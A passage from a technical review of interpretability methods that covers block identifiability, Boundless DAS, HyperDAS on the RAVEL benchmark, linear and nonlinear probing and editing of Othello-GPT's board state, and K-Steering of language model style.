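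The guarantee covers all abstractions at once, so a change that mixes blocks may still preserve a particular one. For example, four binary variables could form the blocks $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$, with each concept the XOR of its block. XORing $x_3$ into both $x_1$ and $x_2$ mixes the blocks, but the two copies of $x_3$ cancel and the first concept keeps its value. So the theorem shows that if a RevNet mixes blocks, we cannot assume that its blocks mean the same as those of another map, but it does not show that the RevNet must be wrong.

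The result matters for learning methods with block identifiability, which recover the same blocks from any random starting point, up to the order of the blocks and invertible changes within each one. Earlier work proved that certain methods have this property under assumptions about how the data arise, for instance that each observation is a sum of separate contributions, one from each block. Zaghw and colleagues show that the remaining ambiguity is harmless for interventions on whole blocks, but this guarantee does not cover interventions on single coordinates inside a block.

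Using identifiable blocks could avoid the dilemma, because the methods that recover them learn from the data alone. DAS trains its map on the algorithm's predicted outputs, so the map can learn the algorithm itself, which a map trained without those outputs cannot do, however flexible it is. But Zaghw and colleagues take the blocks and the abstraction as given, and do not show when a real network's activations meet the assumptions that would make its blocks identifiable.

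Their experiment is correspondingly small. They generated synthetic observations from two pairs of numbers, each pair consisting of a concept and a nuisance value, and trained eleven autoencoders (networks that compress an input and reconstruct it) with two blocks each. One served as the reference, and only four of the other ten reconstructed the observations accurately enough to keep.

Zaghw and colleagues then changed one concept by editing a block in the reference model, and transferred the edit to the other four models with a simple fitted map between corresponding blocks. The normalized error, measured against the observation that the changed concept should have produced, was at most 0.012. The models' ordinary reconstruction error was 0.007 to 0.008, so the edits transferred with little loss. The conditions were favourable because the autoencoders' structure matched the process that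 generated the data, and labelled examples showed which block held which concept. Zaghw and colleagues list recovering blocks from data and testing on real neural networks among the open problems.

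## What is gained when a second network chooses where to intervene?

Before using DAS or the invertible maps of the previous section, a researcher has to choose a layer, a token position and the number of dimensions to swap. A bad choice can make them miss a variable that the network represents, and a large model has too many combinations to try them all. Boundless DAS learns the number of dimensions by gradient descent. HyperDAS selects the token positions and the subspace for each pair of prompts with a hypernetwork, a second network trained to produce the settings for another computation.

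### Learning how many dimensions to swap

If an activation has 1,024 numbers, DAS would in principle need a separate run for every width from 1 to 1,024. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, avoided this with Boundless DAS, which gives each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1. For coordinate $i$ the weight is

$$m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{i-b_1}{\beta}\right)\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{b_2-i}{\beta}\right)$$

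Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The numbers $b_1$ and $b_2$ mark the ends of the variable's block of coordinates, and $\beta$ sets how sharp those ends are. The swap moves coordinate $i$ a fraction $m_i$ of the way from its base value to its source value.

Suppose the block runs from 0 to 100. With $\beta = 10$, coordinates 90, 100 and 110 have weights of 0.73, 0.5 and 0.27. With $\beta = 1$, the weights are 1.00, 0.5 and 0.00. Gradient descent can move a boundary only if a small shift changes the output, so training starts with soft edges and gradually lowers $\beta$. For evaluation, the method rounds every weight to 0 or 1, which gives an ordinary DAS swap.

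Wu and colleagues applied this to Alpaca, a 2023 language model with 7 billion parameters. The prompt gives a price range and an amount, and the model should say yes only if the amount lies in the range. Alpaca answered correctly 85% of the time. An algorithm with one variable, for whether the amount exceeds the lower bound, reached an IIA of 0.90 at its best location, and one with a variable for each bound reached 0.86. Two other algorithms, which store the midpoint of the range or the range as a whole, reached 0.70 and 0.72. In successful runs, the learned block shrank to 5–10% of the coordinates with no loss of IIA.

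They also ran the method on a network of the same size with random weights. IIA reached up to 69%, close to the 66% from always giving the most frequent answer, and fell to zero when they changed the prompts or used another random network. On Alpaca, an alignment trained on one price range scored 94% on that range and 95% on a new one. This is good evidence that the method found something in Alpaca, and that testing on new prompts matters more than the training score.

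With Boundless DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer and token position. Wu and colleagues tried seven layers and a range of positions, using a rotation with 16.8 million parameters.

### How HyperDAS builds an intervention

Sun, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *HyperDAS*, automated the choice of token positions. The researcher still picks the layer, but describes the concept in words. Take "the country of a city" as the description, "Vienna is in" as the base prompt and "I love Paris" as the source prompt. The target model is Llama 3 8B, and its weights stay frozen. The method has four steps:

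1. **Encode the concept.** The hypernetwork, a transformer with eight blocks, reads the description. Every block also attends to the target model's activations on both prompts, at all layers. The result is a single vector $e$.
2. **Pair the tokens.** For each base token, the hypernetwork scores every source token as a partner, using $e$ and the two activations. It also scores the option of leaving the base token alone. A softmax function turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the weighted average of the activations, $\tilde h$, is the replacement value.
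3. **Select the subspace.** A small network turns $e$ into a vector $v$. The method then reflects a stored $k$-dimensional subspace, which is the same for all prompts, in the plane perpendicular to $v$.
4. **Swap.** Within the reflected subspace, the base activation takes the value of $\tilde h$.

In the example, the base token "nna" (the end of "Vienna") pairs with "Paris", and after the swap the target model continues "Vienna is in" with "France".

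The reflection in step 3 is a Householder transformation. If the $k$ rows of $R'$ are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the stored subspace, then

$$H = I - 2\,\frac{v v^{\top}}{v^{\top} v}, \qquad R = R'H, \qquad h' = h_b + R^{\top}R\,(\tilde h - h_b)$$

A reflection preserves lengths and angles, so the rows of $R$ are again perpendicular directions of length 1. It can turn one subspace into another with little computation and without training a new rotation for each concept.

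### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose the stored subspace is the horizontal axis, $R' = (1, 0)$, the base activation is (2, 1), and the replacement value is (1, 3). Without a reflection, the swap replaces the base's horizontal coordinate, 2, with 1 and gives (1, 1).

With $v = (1, -2)$, the formula gives

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} - \frac{2}{5}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -2 \\ -2 & 4 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & -0.6 \end{pmatrix}$$

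so the swapped direction is $R = (0.6, 0.8)$. Along it, the base activation has the value 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the replacement has 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3. The swap adds one unit in that direction and gives (2.6, 1.8). With $v = (1, -1)$, the reflection exchanges the axes, and the swap gives (2, 3).

All three results lie on the circle whose diameter joins the base and replacement activations. In higher dimensions, every swap of this kind puts the edited activation on the corresponding sphere. DAS uses one subspace for all pairs, so it cannot adjust where on the sphere the edited activation lands for each pair. In HyperDAS, $v$ depends on the two prompts, so the hypernetwork can choose that point separately for each pair.

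Each swap is therefore linear once $v$ is fixed, so doubling the difference between the two activations doubles the edit. But a new source prompt can also change $v$, which means the whole procedure is not a fixed linear map. Because $v$ can vary, a good HyperDAS result supports only the claim that a suitable subspace exists for each pair of prompts, whereas a good DAS result supports the claim that one subspace holds the country for every city.

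The XOR example from the first section shows what this freedom can and cannot do with a nonlinear code. With base (0, 1) and source (1, 0), swapping a single coordinate wrongly changes $V$, but swapping along the diagonal direction (1, 1) leaves the activation as it was. A hypernetwork could select that direction for this pair, but it would have to work out that $V$ is the same on both inputs, which means computing the XOR itself. With base (0, 0) and source (1, 0), the right result is (0, 1), which is not on the circle of points that a choice of direction can reach. Sun and colleagues say that HyperDAS will succeed only if linear features carry the concept.

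The reflection tightly limits how much the subspace can vary between concepts. It leaves every direction perpendicular to $v$ unchanged, and at least 127 dimensions of a 128-dimensional subspace are perpendicular to $v$. The subspaces for any two concepts therefore share at least 126 dimensions. Sun and colleagues found that the vectors $v$ form clusters, one for each attribute of a city, and suggested that different subspaces might explain why HyperDAS can separate the attributes. But those subspaces differ in at most two dimensions. Perhaps the shared directions have little effect on the answers, or perhaps the token pairing partly explains the separation.

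### The RAVEL benchmark

Sun and colleagues tested HyperDAS on RAVEL (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for methods that claim to isolate one attribute of a thing from the others. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations, with between 563 and 3,552 examples of each. A city's attributes include its country, language, continent, time zone, latitude and longitude.

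To test a candidate subspace for "continent", the researcher runs "Paris is in the continent of" and swaps in the subspace's value from a sentence about Tokyo. The answer should change from Europe to Asia. The same swap on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as French. This gives two scores:

- **Cause** is the share of swaps that change the target attribute to the source's value.
- **Iso** (for isolation) is the share of swaps that leave the answer unchanged when the prompt asks about another attribute.

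The Disentangle score is the average of the Cause and Iso scores. A method that never changes anything has a Cause near 0 and an Iso near 100, so it gets about 50. In the original tests on Llama 2 7B, copying the entire activation scored 40.5 on new entities, plain DAS scored 56.5, and multi-task DAS (MDAS) scored 60.1. MDAS adds a penalty to the DAS training loss for changing other attributes. *SAEBench* (2025) later adopted the test for sparse autoencoders.

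Two attributes may also be inseparable in the model itself. Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate country from language, and latitude from longitude, with all five supervised methods they tried. Even a sound method may therefore be unable to reach an Iso score of 100.

When Huang and colleagues varied the size of the subspace from about 1% to about 50% of the dimensions, larger subspaces generally raised Cause and lowered Iso, as one would expect if they carry more of the target attribute and more of everything else. Sun and colleagues tried between 32 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096 and chose 128, or about 3%.

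### HyperDAS against multi-task DAS

The baseline for HyperDAS was MDAS, which always swapped at the last token of the entity's name. These are the scores on Llama 3 8B, with the best layer between 10 and 15 for each method and a separate HyperDAS for each type of entity:

| Entity type | MDAS: Cause | MDAS: Iso | HyperDAS: Cause | HyperDAS: Iso |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City | 55.8 | 77.9 | 70.8 | 93.9 |
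| Nobel laureate | 56.0 | 93.5 | 55.4 | 95.1 |
| Occupation | 50.7 | 88.1 | 50.4 | 99.1 |
| Physical object | 85.0 | 97.9 | 92.7 | 97.2 |
| Verb | 74.3 | 79.6 | 93.0 | 98.9 |

HyperDAS raised the average Disentangle score to 84.7, from 76.0 with MDAS, but most of the gain came from cities and verbs. For Nobel laureates the two methods scored about the same. For occupations HyperDAS changed the intended answer no more often than MDAS did, but it disturbed the other answers less. A single HyperDAS trained on all five types scored about 81.

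Sun and colleagues tested how much of the gain on cities depends on reading the prompts by removing the hypernetwork's attention to the target model. The vector $v$ then depends only on the description, so each concept has one fixed subspace, as in DAS. The Disentangle score fell from 82.4 to 76.1, still well above the 66.9 of MDAS, so more than half of the improvement over MDAS doesn't need a subspace that varies with the prompts. Most of the drop came from Iso, which fell by 10 points, while Cause fell by less than 3. Access to the prompts therefore mainly helped the hypernetwork avoid changing answers that should stay the same.

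Another ablation replaced the transformer with a lookup table that stores a vector for each concept, and the score dropped to 31.0, worse than with no intervention. The table could in principle store the same vectors that the transformer produces from the description alone, so the low score looks like a failure of training.

These results also don't include a score for a random subspace. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, 2026) reports one for Llama 3.1 8B under a different protocol, in which half of the test prompts ask about another attribute. Averaged over layers, a random subspace scored 62% on continent, 51% on country and 56% on language. The DAS scores in the first section's table are only 7 to 13 points higher. Scores in this range are therefore less impressive than they seem, though the HyperDAS scores on cities and verbs are far enough from 50% that this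 matters little.

Training HyperDAS for one epoch on the country attribute also took 2.4 times as much computation as training MDAS. But HyperDAS uses less memory when many attributes are needed at once, because MDAS needs a new matrix for each. For all 23 attributes in RAVEL, Sun and colleagues put the totals at 68 GB for HyperDAS and 110 GB for MDAS.

### Which shortcuts do the safeguards block?

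A network with this much information could score well on RAVEL without finding any subspace that isolates an attribute. Sun and colleagues discuss this problem and took several steps to guard against it.

The hypernetwork's most obvious shortcut is to compare the description with the question. If the description is "latitude" and the base prompt asks for a country, the answer should stay the same, so the hypernetwork can select the "leave alone" option for every token. Sun and colleagues saw HyperDAS learn this, so they now hide the activations of all tokens from the mention of the attribute onward. In a model like Llama, an activation depends only on the tokens up to that point, so the visible activations can't contain the hidden words. The wording before the attribute may still hint at the question. For example, a prompt that opens with "People in" is more likely to be about language than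 about latitude. Because the test prompts differ from the training prompts, the hypernetwork can't succeed by memorizing them, but it could still learn regularities like this. Access to the prompts mostly raised Iso, so I would want to see this tested.

 

Blending is a different problem. During training, a base token can receive a weighted mixture of many source activations, and a flexible enough mixture is close to an arbitrary steering vector. The sparsity loss penalizes a source token whose weights over the base tokens add up to more than 1:

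$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}} = \frac{1}{C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} \begin{cases} S_c & \text{if } S_c > 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

$S_c$ is the sum of the weights for source token $c$, and $C$ is the number of source tokens. Without this loss, HyperDAS copied the last token of the source entity into most of the base prompt. When the loss was too strong, the method blended all the source activations. These two versions and one with a moderate loss all scored about 94% on occupations when the weights could stay fractional, so the training score did not distinguish them.

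The versions differed in how they performed under the test procedure. At test time, a base token and a source token count as a pair only if each has the highest weight for the other, and every other weight is set to zero. Both bad versions failed under this rule. The rule prevents blending, but the hypernetwork can still select different tokens for different prompts, and it selected more than one pair in 53% of cases.

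The selected positions are not always plausible. In the middle layers, HyperDAS usually picked the entity's name, as earlier work would suggest. In a late layer, it often wrote to punctuation in JSON prompts. For three-token names, it read from the last token of the source name at least 95% of the time but wrote to the second-to-last token of the base name. If a position stores a concept, we would expect reading and writing to use the same position. Sun and colleagues therefore also trained a version that treats the two prompts symmetrically. It did slightly better on cities (83.9 against 82.4) but much worse on verbs, where Cause fell from 93.0 to 42.3. A symmetric version trained on all five types scored 54.8, barely above the score with no intervention.

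The last safeguard is that the directions in $R$ are perpendicular. This forces the edit to be a part of the difference between two real activations, so the hypernetwork can't add a vector of its own or make the edit longer than that difference. But a shorter edit can still have a larger effect on the output. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, found that a direction learned by DAS often moves the output further than copying the whole activation does. On a RAVEL task with Llama 3.2 3B, this happened on all 100 test pairs. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the output by 1 and a part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by −2. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, rewards a larger effect, so it favours parts whose effect would be partly cancelled by the rest of the difference,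 which the edit leaves out. HyperDAS uses the same loss and can select a direction for each pair, so it has more opportunity to choose such parts. RAVEL wouldn't detect this, because it measures only whether the answer is right.

The hypernetwork reads the source prompt at every layer of the target model, including layers after the one where the swap takes place. Whatever the subspace, information that the target model computes only in those later layers can therefore influence $v$, so an edit could produce the right country even if the swapped activation did not yet encode it in a usable form. Running HyperDAS on an untrained target model, as Wu and colleagues did for Boundless DAS, would help measure how much of an edit's success the method can produce by itself.

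### Later work with hypernetworks

Muratore and Mathis place HyperDAS in a line of methods that each removed one more manual choice, but they keep one linear subspace for all prompts because, as Sutter and colleagues showed, a nonlinear alignment is weaker evidence. Their method automates the labels instead. The researcher lists the possible answers and gives a rule for which one a swap should produce, and the method reads the expected answer from the model itself rather than from an algorithm. On RAVEL with Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 64% on continent, 54% on country and 60% on language, below DAS on all three.

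Later work has used the hypernetwork mainly for steering. *HyperSteer* (Sun, Baskaran et al., 2025) simplifies HyperDAS so that the network takes a steering instruction and the target model's activations and outputs a vector to add. Because there is no source prompt and no swap, most of the safeguards above no longer apply. That is acceptable if the aim is to change behaviour, but successful steering is then only weak evidence of how the target model represents the concept.

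HyperSteer was trained on about 16,000 instructions and tested on 500 new ones. A language model gave each response three ratings from 0 to 2, for following the instruction, answering the prompt and fluency, and the score is their harmonic mean. On Gemma 2 9B, HyperSteer scored 0.934 on new instructions. Without access to the prompt it scored 0.633, so adapting the vector to the prompt made a large difference. Putting the instruction in the prompt instead scored 1.091.

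*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng et al., 2026) replaced the single vector with a learned path of several small steps and reported a score of 1.113 on the same test, slightly above prompting. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang et al., 2026) compared 23 methods, including both of these, and measured their side effects on knowledge, reasoning and safety. No activation steering method had a stronger effect than prompting without also doing more damage elsewhere.

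## Can a nonlinear probe be used to edit the board state in an Othello-playing transformer?

DAS and HyperDAS need a source input to supply the replacement value, but a probe-guided edit does not. A probe predicts a concept from an activation, so a researcher can calculate how to alter the activation so that the prediction changes, make that edit, and run the rest of the network. With a nonlinear probe, the edit could in principle change a concept that the network encodes nonlinearly. The best-known test of this idea uses Othello, where a short program can compute the correct board after any sequence of moves.

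### A transformer trained only on lists of moves

Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another disc of the same colour. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times during a game, and the legal moves depend on the discs' current colours.

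Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with eight layers and 512-dimensional activations, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its only task was to predict the next move, using a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square except the four in the centre. It was not given the board, the rules or any information about which squares are neighbours.

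On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorizing games can't explain the low error rate. Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training data. A model trained on the remaining games still had an error rate of only 0.02%.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the activation at the latest move. The linear probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(Wx)$, where $x$ is the activation and $W$ is a matrix of learned weights. The two-layer probe computes $\mathrm{softmax}(W_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_2x))$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. These are the error rates in percent:

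| Probe | Network | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Trained | 21.9 | 20.4 | 21.1 | 22.2 | 23.1 |
| Two-layer | Trained | 11.3 | 4.8 | 2.4 | 1.7 | 4.6 |
| Linear | Untrained | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.3 | 28.7 | 28.9 |
| Two-layer | Untrained | 25.5 | 25.5 | 26.0 | 26.2 | 26.4 |

About 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the others at random would be wrong about 23.5% of the time. The linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better, so they had learned very little about colour.

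The two-layer probe did much better than the linear probe on the trained network but not on the untrained one. An untrained network also retains some traces of the moves, so this is evidence that the two-layer probe was not simply computing the board from those traces. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

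### Editing an activation by gradient descent

Training a probe means adjusting its weights $\theta$ while the activations stay fixed. The edit keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the activation:

$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{CE}(p_\theta(x),\,B')}{\partial x}$$

Here $B'$ is the board that the researcher wants the activation to encode, $p_\theta(x)$ is the probe's prediction, and $\alpha$ is the step size. The cross-entropy loss $\mathcal{L}_{CE}$ is small when the probe gives a high probability to the desired state. The full procedure is:

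1. Choose a board $B'$ that differs from the current one in a single square, for example with a black disc on E6 instead of a white one.
2. Run the model on the moves so far, up to a chosen starting layer, and take the activation at the latest move.
3. Apply the update rule repeatedly until that layer's probe predicts the new state of the square.
4. Put the edited activation back and run the next layer.
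5. Edit the output of that layer in the same way, using its own probe, and continue to the last layer.
6. Compare the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on $B'$.

The repetition in step 5 is necessary because later layers also use the activations at earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. In one example, Li and colleagues changed the disc on C4 at layer 5, and the probe at layer 6 predicted the original colour again. After further edits at later layers, the change persisted.

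The best results came from editing five layers, starting at layer 4. Starting earlier disturbs layers that don't yet encode the board reliably, and starting much later leaves the network too few layers to compute moves from the edited board.

An activation encodes all 64 squares, so an edit aimed at one square might change others. Li and colleagues tried adding a term to the loss, weighted by $\beta$, that penalized changes to the other 63 squares. The average number of errors was 0.22 without the penalty and between 0.19 and 0.77 with it, so the penalty did not clearly help.

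### Do the predicted moves follow the edited board?

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on 1,000 board positions that legal play can reach and 1,000 that it cannot. For an edited board with $N$ legal moves, they took the model's $N$ most probable moves and counted as errors every illegal move included and every legal move left out. The baseline is the same count for the unedited model's predictions, compared with the edited board.

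| Boards | No edit | Gradient edit |
|---|---|---|
| Reachable by legal play | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Unreachable | 2.59 | 0.06 |

Each illegal move among the top $N$ displaces a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors over 1,000 cases therefore means 120 errors, or 60 illegal moves. These affect at most 60 cases, so the predictions matched the edited board exactly in at least 94% of cases.

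This is better evidence than a high IIA from a flexible alignment map, which may only have learned the outputs it was trained on. The Othello probes were trained only to classify squares, without using the model's moves after an edit. Li and colleagues did use the error count to choose the starting layer, but that one choice cannot encode the answers to a thousand positions.

The edits also work on boards that no legal game can reach, so they probably don't just move the activation to that of some familiar game. Still, these results show only that the edits change something the model uses to predict moves, not that the model encodes the board in the same nonlinear way as the probe.

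Li and colleagues also used the edits to explain single predictions by changing each square in turn and recording how far the probability of the top move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were those that made the move legal. In a model trained on about 112,000 championship games, many other squares mattered too, as expected if it had learned some strategy.

### The board is linear from the point of view of the player to move

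Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same Othello-GPT but labelled each square as mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means that the disc belongs to the player whose turn it is. With these labels, a linear probe was 99.6% accurate at its best layer. With the black and white labels, the best linear probe was 75.0% accurate and the best two-layer probe was 98.7% accurate.

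The difference comes from the XOR pattern described in the first section. A disc is white if it is mine and white is to move, or if it is yours and black is to move, so "white" is the XOR of "mine" and "black to move". If the activation encodes both of those linearly and independently, no weighted sum of its values separates white discs from black ones, but a two-layer probe can combine them. The probe's high accuracy suggests that it did so. The untrained network was not a sufficient control because it had no representation of ownership for the probe to combine with the turn.

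Nanda and colleagues then edited the board by adding a vector to the activation at every layer. To turn an opponent's disc into one's own, they pushed the activation in the "mine" direction, and to remove a disc, they pushed it in the "empty" direction. They ran the earlier benchmark of 1,000 cases and counted errors in the same way:

| Change to the board | No edit | Gradient edit | Adding a vector |
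|---|---|---|---|
| Change a disc's colour | 2.72 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Remove a disc | 2.73 | 0.11 | 0.02 |

A simplified calculation shows why both methods work. Let $m$ be 1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The product $mt$ is then 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, so a nonlinear probe could use it as a score for "black". The derivative of $mt$ with respect to $m$ is $t$, so a gradient edit to make a disc white lowers $m$ when black is to move and raises it when white is. The probe's nonlinearity determines only the sign of a push along a fixed direction. With the relative labels, the researcher already knows the sign and doesn't need a gradient.

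### What does the success of a nonlinear probe establish?

The two-layer probe did outperform the linear probe, and its edits did have an effect, but it was wrong to infer from this that the network encodes the board nonlinearly. If a linear probe fails and a nonlinear probe succeeds, the label may be a nonlinear function of variables that the network encodes linearly. A linear probe may then work with a different label, and failing to think of that label is not evidence that it doesn't exist.

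By this report's definition, Othello-GPT has a nonlinear code for disc colour but not for ownership, since no linear subspace isolates colour. Given whose turn it is, colour and ownership determine each other, so describing the board by colour and turn gives the same information as describing it by ownership and turn. Geiger and colleagues treat a change of variables like this as a translation between two descriptions of the same system.

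There is still a reason to prefer ownership over colour, even without a preference for linear representations. Whether a move is legal depends only on which discs are mine and which are yours, so a later layer needs to know whose turn it is if it reads colour, but not if it reads ownership. Nanda and colleagues also found some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that copy information between positions, that attend only to the current player's moves and others that attend only to the opponent's, which is consistent with the network computing ownership directly.

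They warn that what counts as a natural feature may depend on the observer. Their example is a neuron whose value is the squared distance between two objects. It looks like a nonlinear representation of distance, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so a network that computes gravitational force might be representing that quantity directly. Other apparently nonlinear codes could have a similar explanation, although the Othello result doesn't show that a simpler label always exists.

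### How later work tested the Othello result

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) repeats an older worry that because the original probes were nonlinear, they may have computed the board instead of the model. This is partly right for colour, since the probe had to combine ownership with whose turn it was. The objection applies less to the linear result for ownership, although even a linear probe can score well if its target is easy to predict from the moves.

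Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how easy it is. He trained classifiers on summaries of the moves, without using Othello-GPT at all. The richest summary recorded which squares players had filled, who had filled them and how long ago, but left out all the changes of colour. These classifiers set a floor, and a probe's score is the share of the remaining gap to perfect accuracy that it closes:

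$$U = \frac{\text{probe accuracy} - \text{floor}}{1 - \text{floor}}$$

| Labels | Probe | Accuracy | Floor | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white, empty | Linear | 0.74 | 0.80 | −0.30 |
| Black, white, empty | Nonlinear | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Mine, theirs, empty | Linear | 0.99 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

The linear probe for colour did worse than a classifier that never sees the model. The nonlinear probe, despite its seemingly high accuracy, closed less than half of the gap between that baseline and perfect accuracy. The linear probe for ownership closed nearly all of it, which is strong evidence that the activations encode the effects of captures. Garg trained on about 4,700 positions per square, fewer than in the original experiments, so his probe accuracies are probably too low. He also notes that a summary that roughly estimated the captures would raise the baseline.

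Other researchers checked whether the result depends on one network. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that linear probes for the relative board succeed even on a single-layer transformer. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) criticizes the original probing method as a possible source of spurious results and uses a different one. It trains seven types of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and tests whether their representations can be matched to board positions without labelled examples of the correspondence. Accuracy reached 99% in some cases. This supports the claim that models learn the layout of the board, but matching positions doesn't test whether editing a disc's owner in the model's representation changes its moves.

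*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes the usual account, in which the model updates the board state and then uses it to find legal moves. However, Nanda and colleagues had found that from about move 30 onward, the correct legal moves often appeared in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could first read the whole board correctly. The model may use a simpler method late in the game, when few squares are empty and most of them are legal moves.

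Edits to the board still worked at that stage, with 0.112 errors per case compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network contains several circuits for the same task, or that early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board. A successful edit therefore shows that the board representation affects the moves, but not that nothing else does.

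### K-Steering: following a classifier's gradient in a language model

The update rule does not depend on Othello. Oozeer, Marks and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Steering*, used it to control several features of a language model's responses at once, such as tone or style of argument. Adding a separate steering vector for each feature often works poorly, because the vectors interfere with one another. Their method, K-Steering, trains one classifier with two hidden layers to recognize all the styles from an activation. It then follows the gradient of this loss:

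$$\mathcal{L}(a) = -\frac{1}{|T^+|}\sum_{c\in T^+} g_c(a) + \frac{1}{|T^-|}\sum_{c\in T^-} g_c(a)$$

$T^+$ is the set of wanted styles, $T^-$ is the set of unwanted ones, and $g_c(a)$ is the classifier's raw score for style $c$ on activation $a$. Each step is $a_{k+1} = a_k - \alpha\gamma^k\,\nabla\mathcal{L}(a_k)$, where $\gamma$ shrinks the step size over time. The Othello experiments use the same rule with a different loss.

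If the classifier were linear, the gradient would be the same at every activation, and the method would reduce to adding a fixed steering vector. With a nonlinear classifier, the added vector depends on the starting activation. For example, on the circle of months in the first section, the gradient towards May could point in opposite directions from January and September.

Oozeer and colleagues compared K-Steering with contrastive activation addition (CAA), which adds the difference between the average activations for responses in one style and in others. They tuned the strength of each method to the largest value at which another language model still judged the text coherent. A second classifier then read the activations at the final layer. These are the average increases in the probability it gave to the wanted tones:

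| Tones requested | Method | OLMo 2 7B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CAA | 0.11 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| 1 | K-Steering | 0.37 | 0.17 | 0.46 |
| 2 | CAA | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 2 | K-Steering | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| 3 | CAA | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| 3 | K-Steering | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

K-Steering did better in eight of the nine comparisons. Its advantage was largest for a single tone, even though the method is meant to combine several. On general-knowledge questions, it matched the accuracy of the unsteered models, while CAA lost up to 4.5 percentage points, but this test included only three questions from each of 57 subjects.

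The case for K-Steering over CAA is weaker when both methods steer every layer. On six pairs of debating styles in Llama 3.2 3B, a language model judge scored K-Steering higher on two pairs, CAA higher on two, and the methods equally on the other two. Taking several small steps instead of one often improved K-Steering's score, but large steps quickly made the text incoherent. The multi-step version also required far more computation than the alternatives because of the search for the right step size and number of steps.

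To remove a style, Oozeer and colleagues propose reflecting the activation in a single step, using the Householder transformation that HyperDAS applies to its subspace. The reflection reverses the activation's component along $v$, the gradient of the unwanted style's score. This lowers the score, at least to a first approximation, when that component is positive, but pushes the activation towards the unwanted style when it is negative. This may partly explain why the reflection beat removing a fixed direction on six of ten debating styles but did worse on most conversational tones, usually by a small margin.

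### When does an edit satisfy the probe but not the network?

Gradient descent changes whatever affects the probe's output most quickly, whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a probe reads a disc's colour from the product $mt$, where the activation encodes ownership as $m = \pm 1$ and the turn more strongly, as $t = \pm 2$. A black disc that belongs to the player to move is at $(m, t) = (1, 2)$. The gradient of $mt$ there is $(t, m) = (2, 1)$, and subtracting it once gives $(-1, 1)$. The probe now reads the disc as white because $m$, which encodes its owner, has changed sign.

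Now suppose the strengths are swapped, with $m = \pm 2$ and $t = \pm 1$. The same disc is at (2, 1), the gradient is (1, 2), and the edit gives (1, −1). The probe again reads the disc as white, but this time the edit has changed the turn, and the disc still belongs to the player to move. If the later layers find legal moves from ownership alone, the edit has little or no effect on them. Only the network's behaviour can distinguish the two cases, because the probe's output is the same in both.

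In Othello, the low error counts show that the edits rarely went wrong in this way. The evidence for K-Steering is less clear, because the classifier that measured its success may respond to the same superficial patterns as the one that guided the edits. Oozeer and colleagues trained the measuring classifier on different data and at the final layer, but with the same architecture and training procedure.

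They therefore asked a language model to judge the responses for the style combinations where the classifier's scores for K-Steering and CAA differed most. The judge and the classifier scored the same method higher in 10 of 15 cases. With one tone on Mistral 7B, K-Steering's average advantage in classifier score was 0.22, so its advantage on the judged combination was at least that large. But the judge gave K-Steering 0.37 and CAA 0.36.

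Another problem is that the probe is trained on natural activations, which leaves its output on unnatural ones largely unconstrained. Following its gradient can therefore move an activation off-manifold, where the probe's output may change a great deal without a matching change in what the network represents. Attackers exploit the same weakness when they make small changes to an image to fool a classifier. K-Steering extends a method that Kirch and colleagues (2024) used to construct attacks on a language model's activations.

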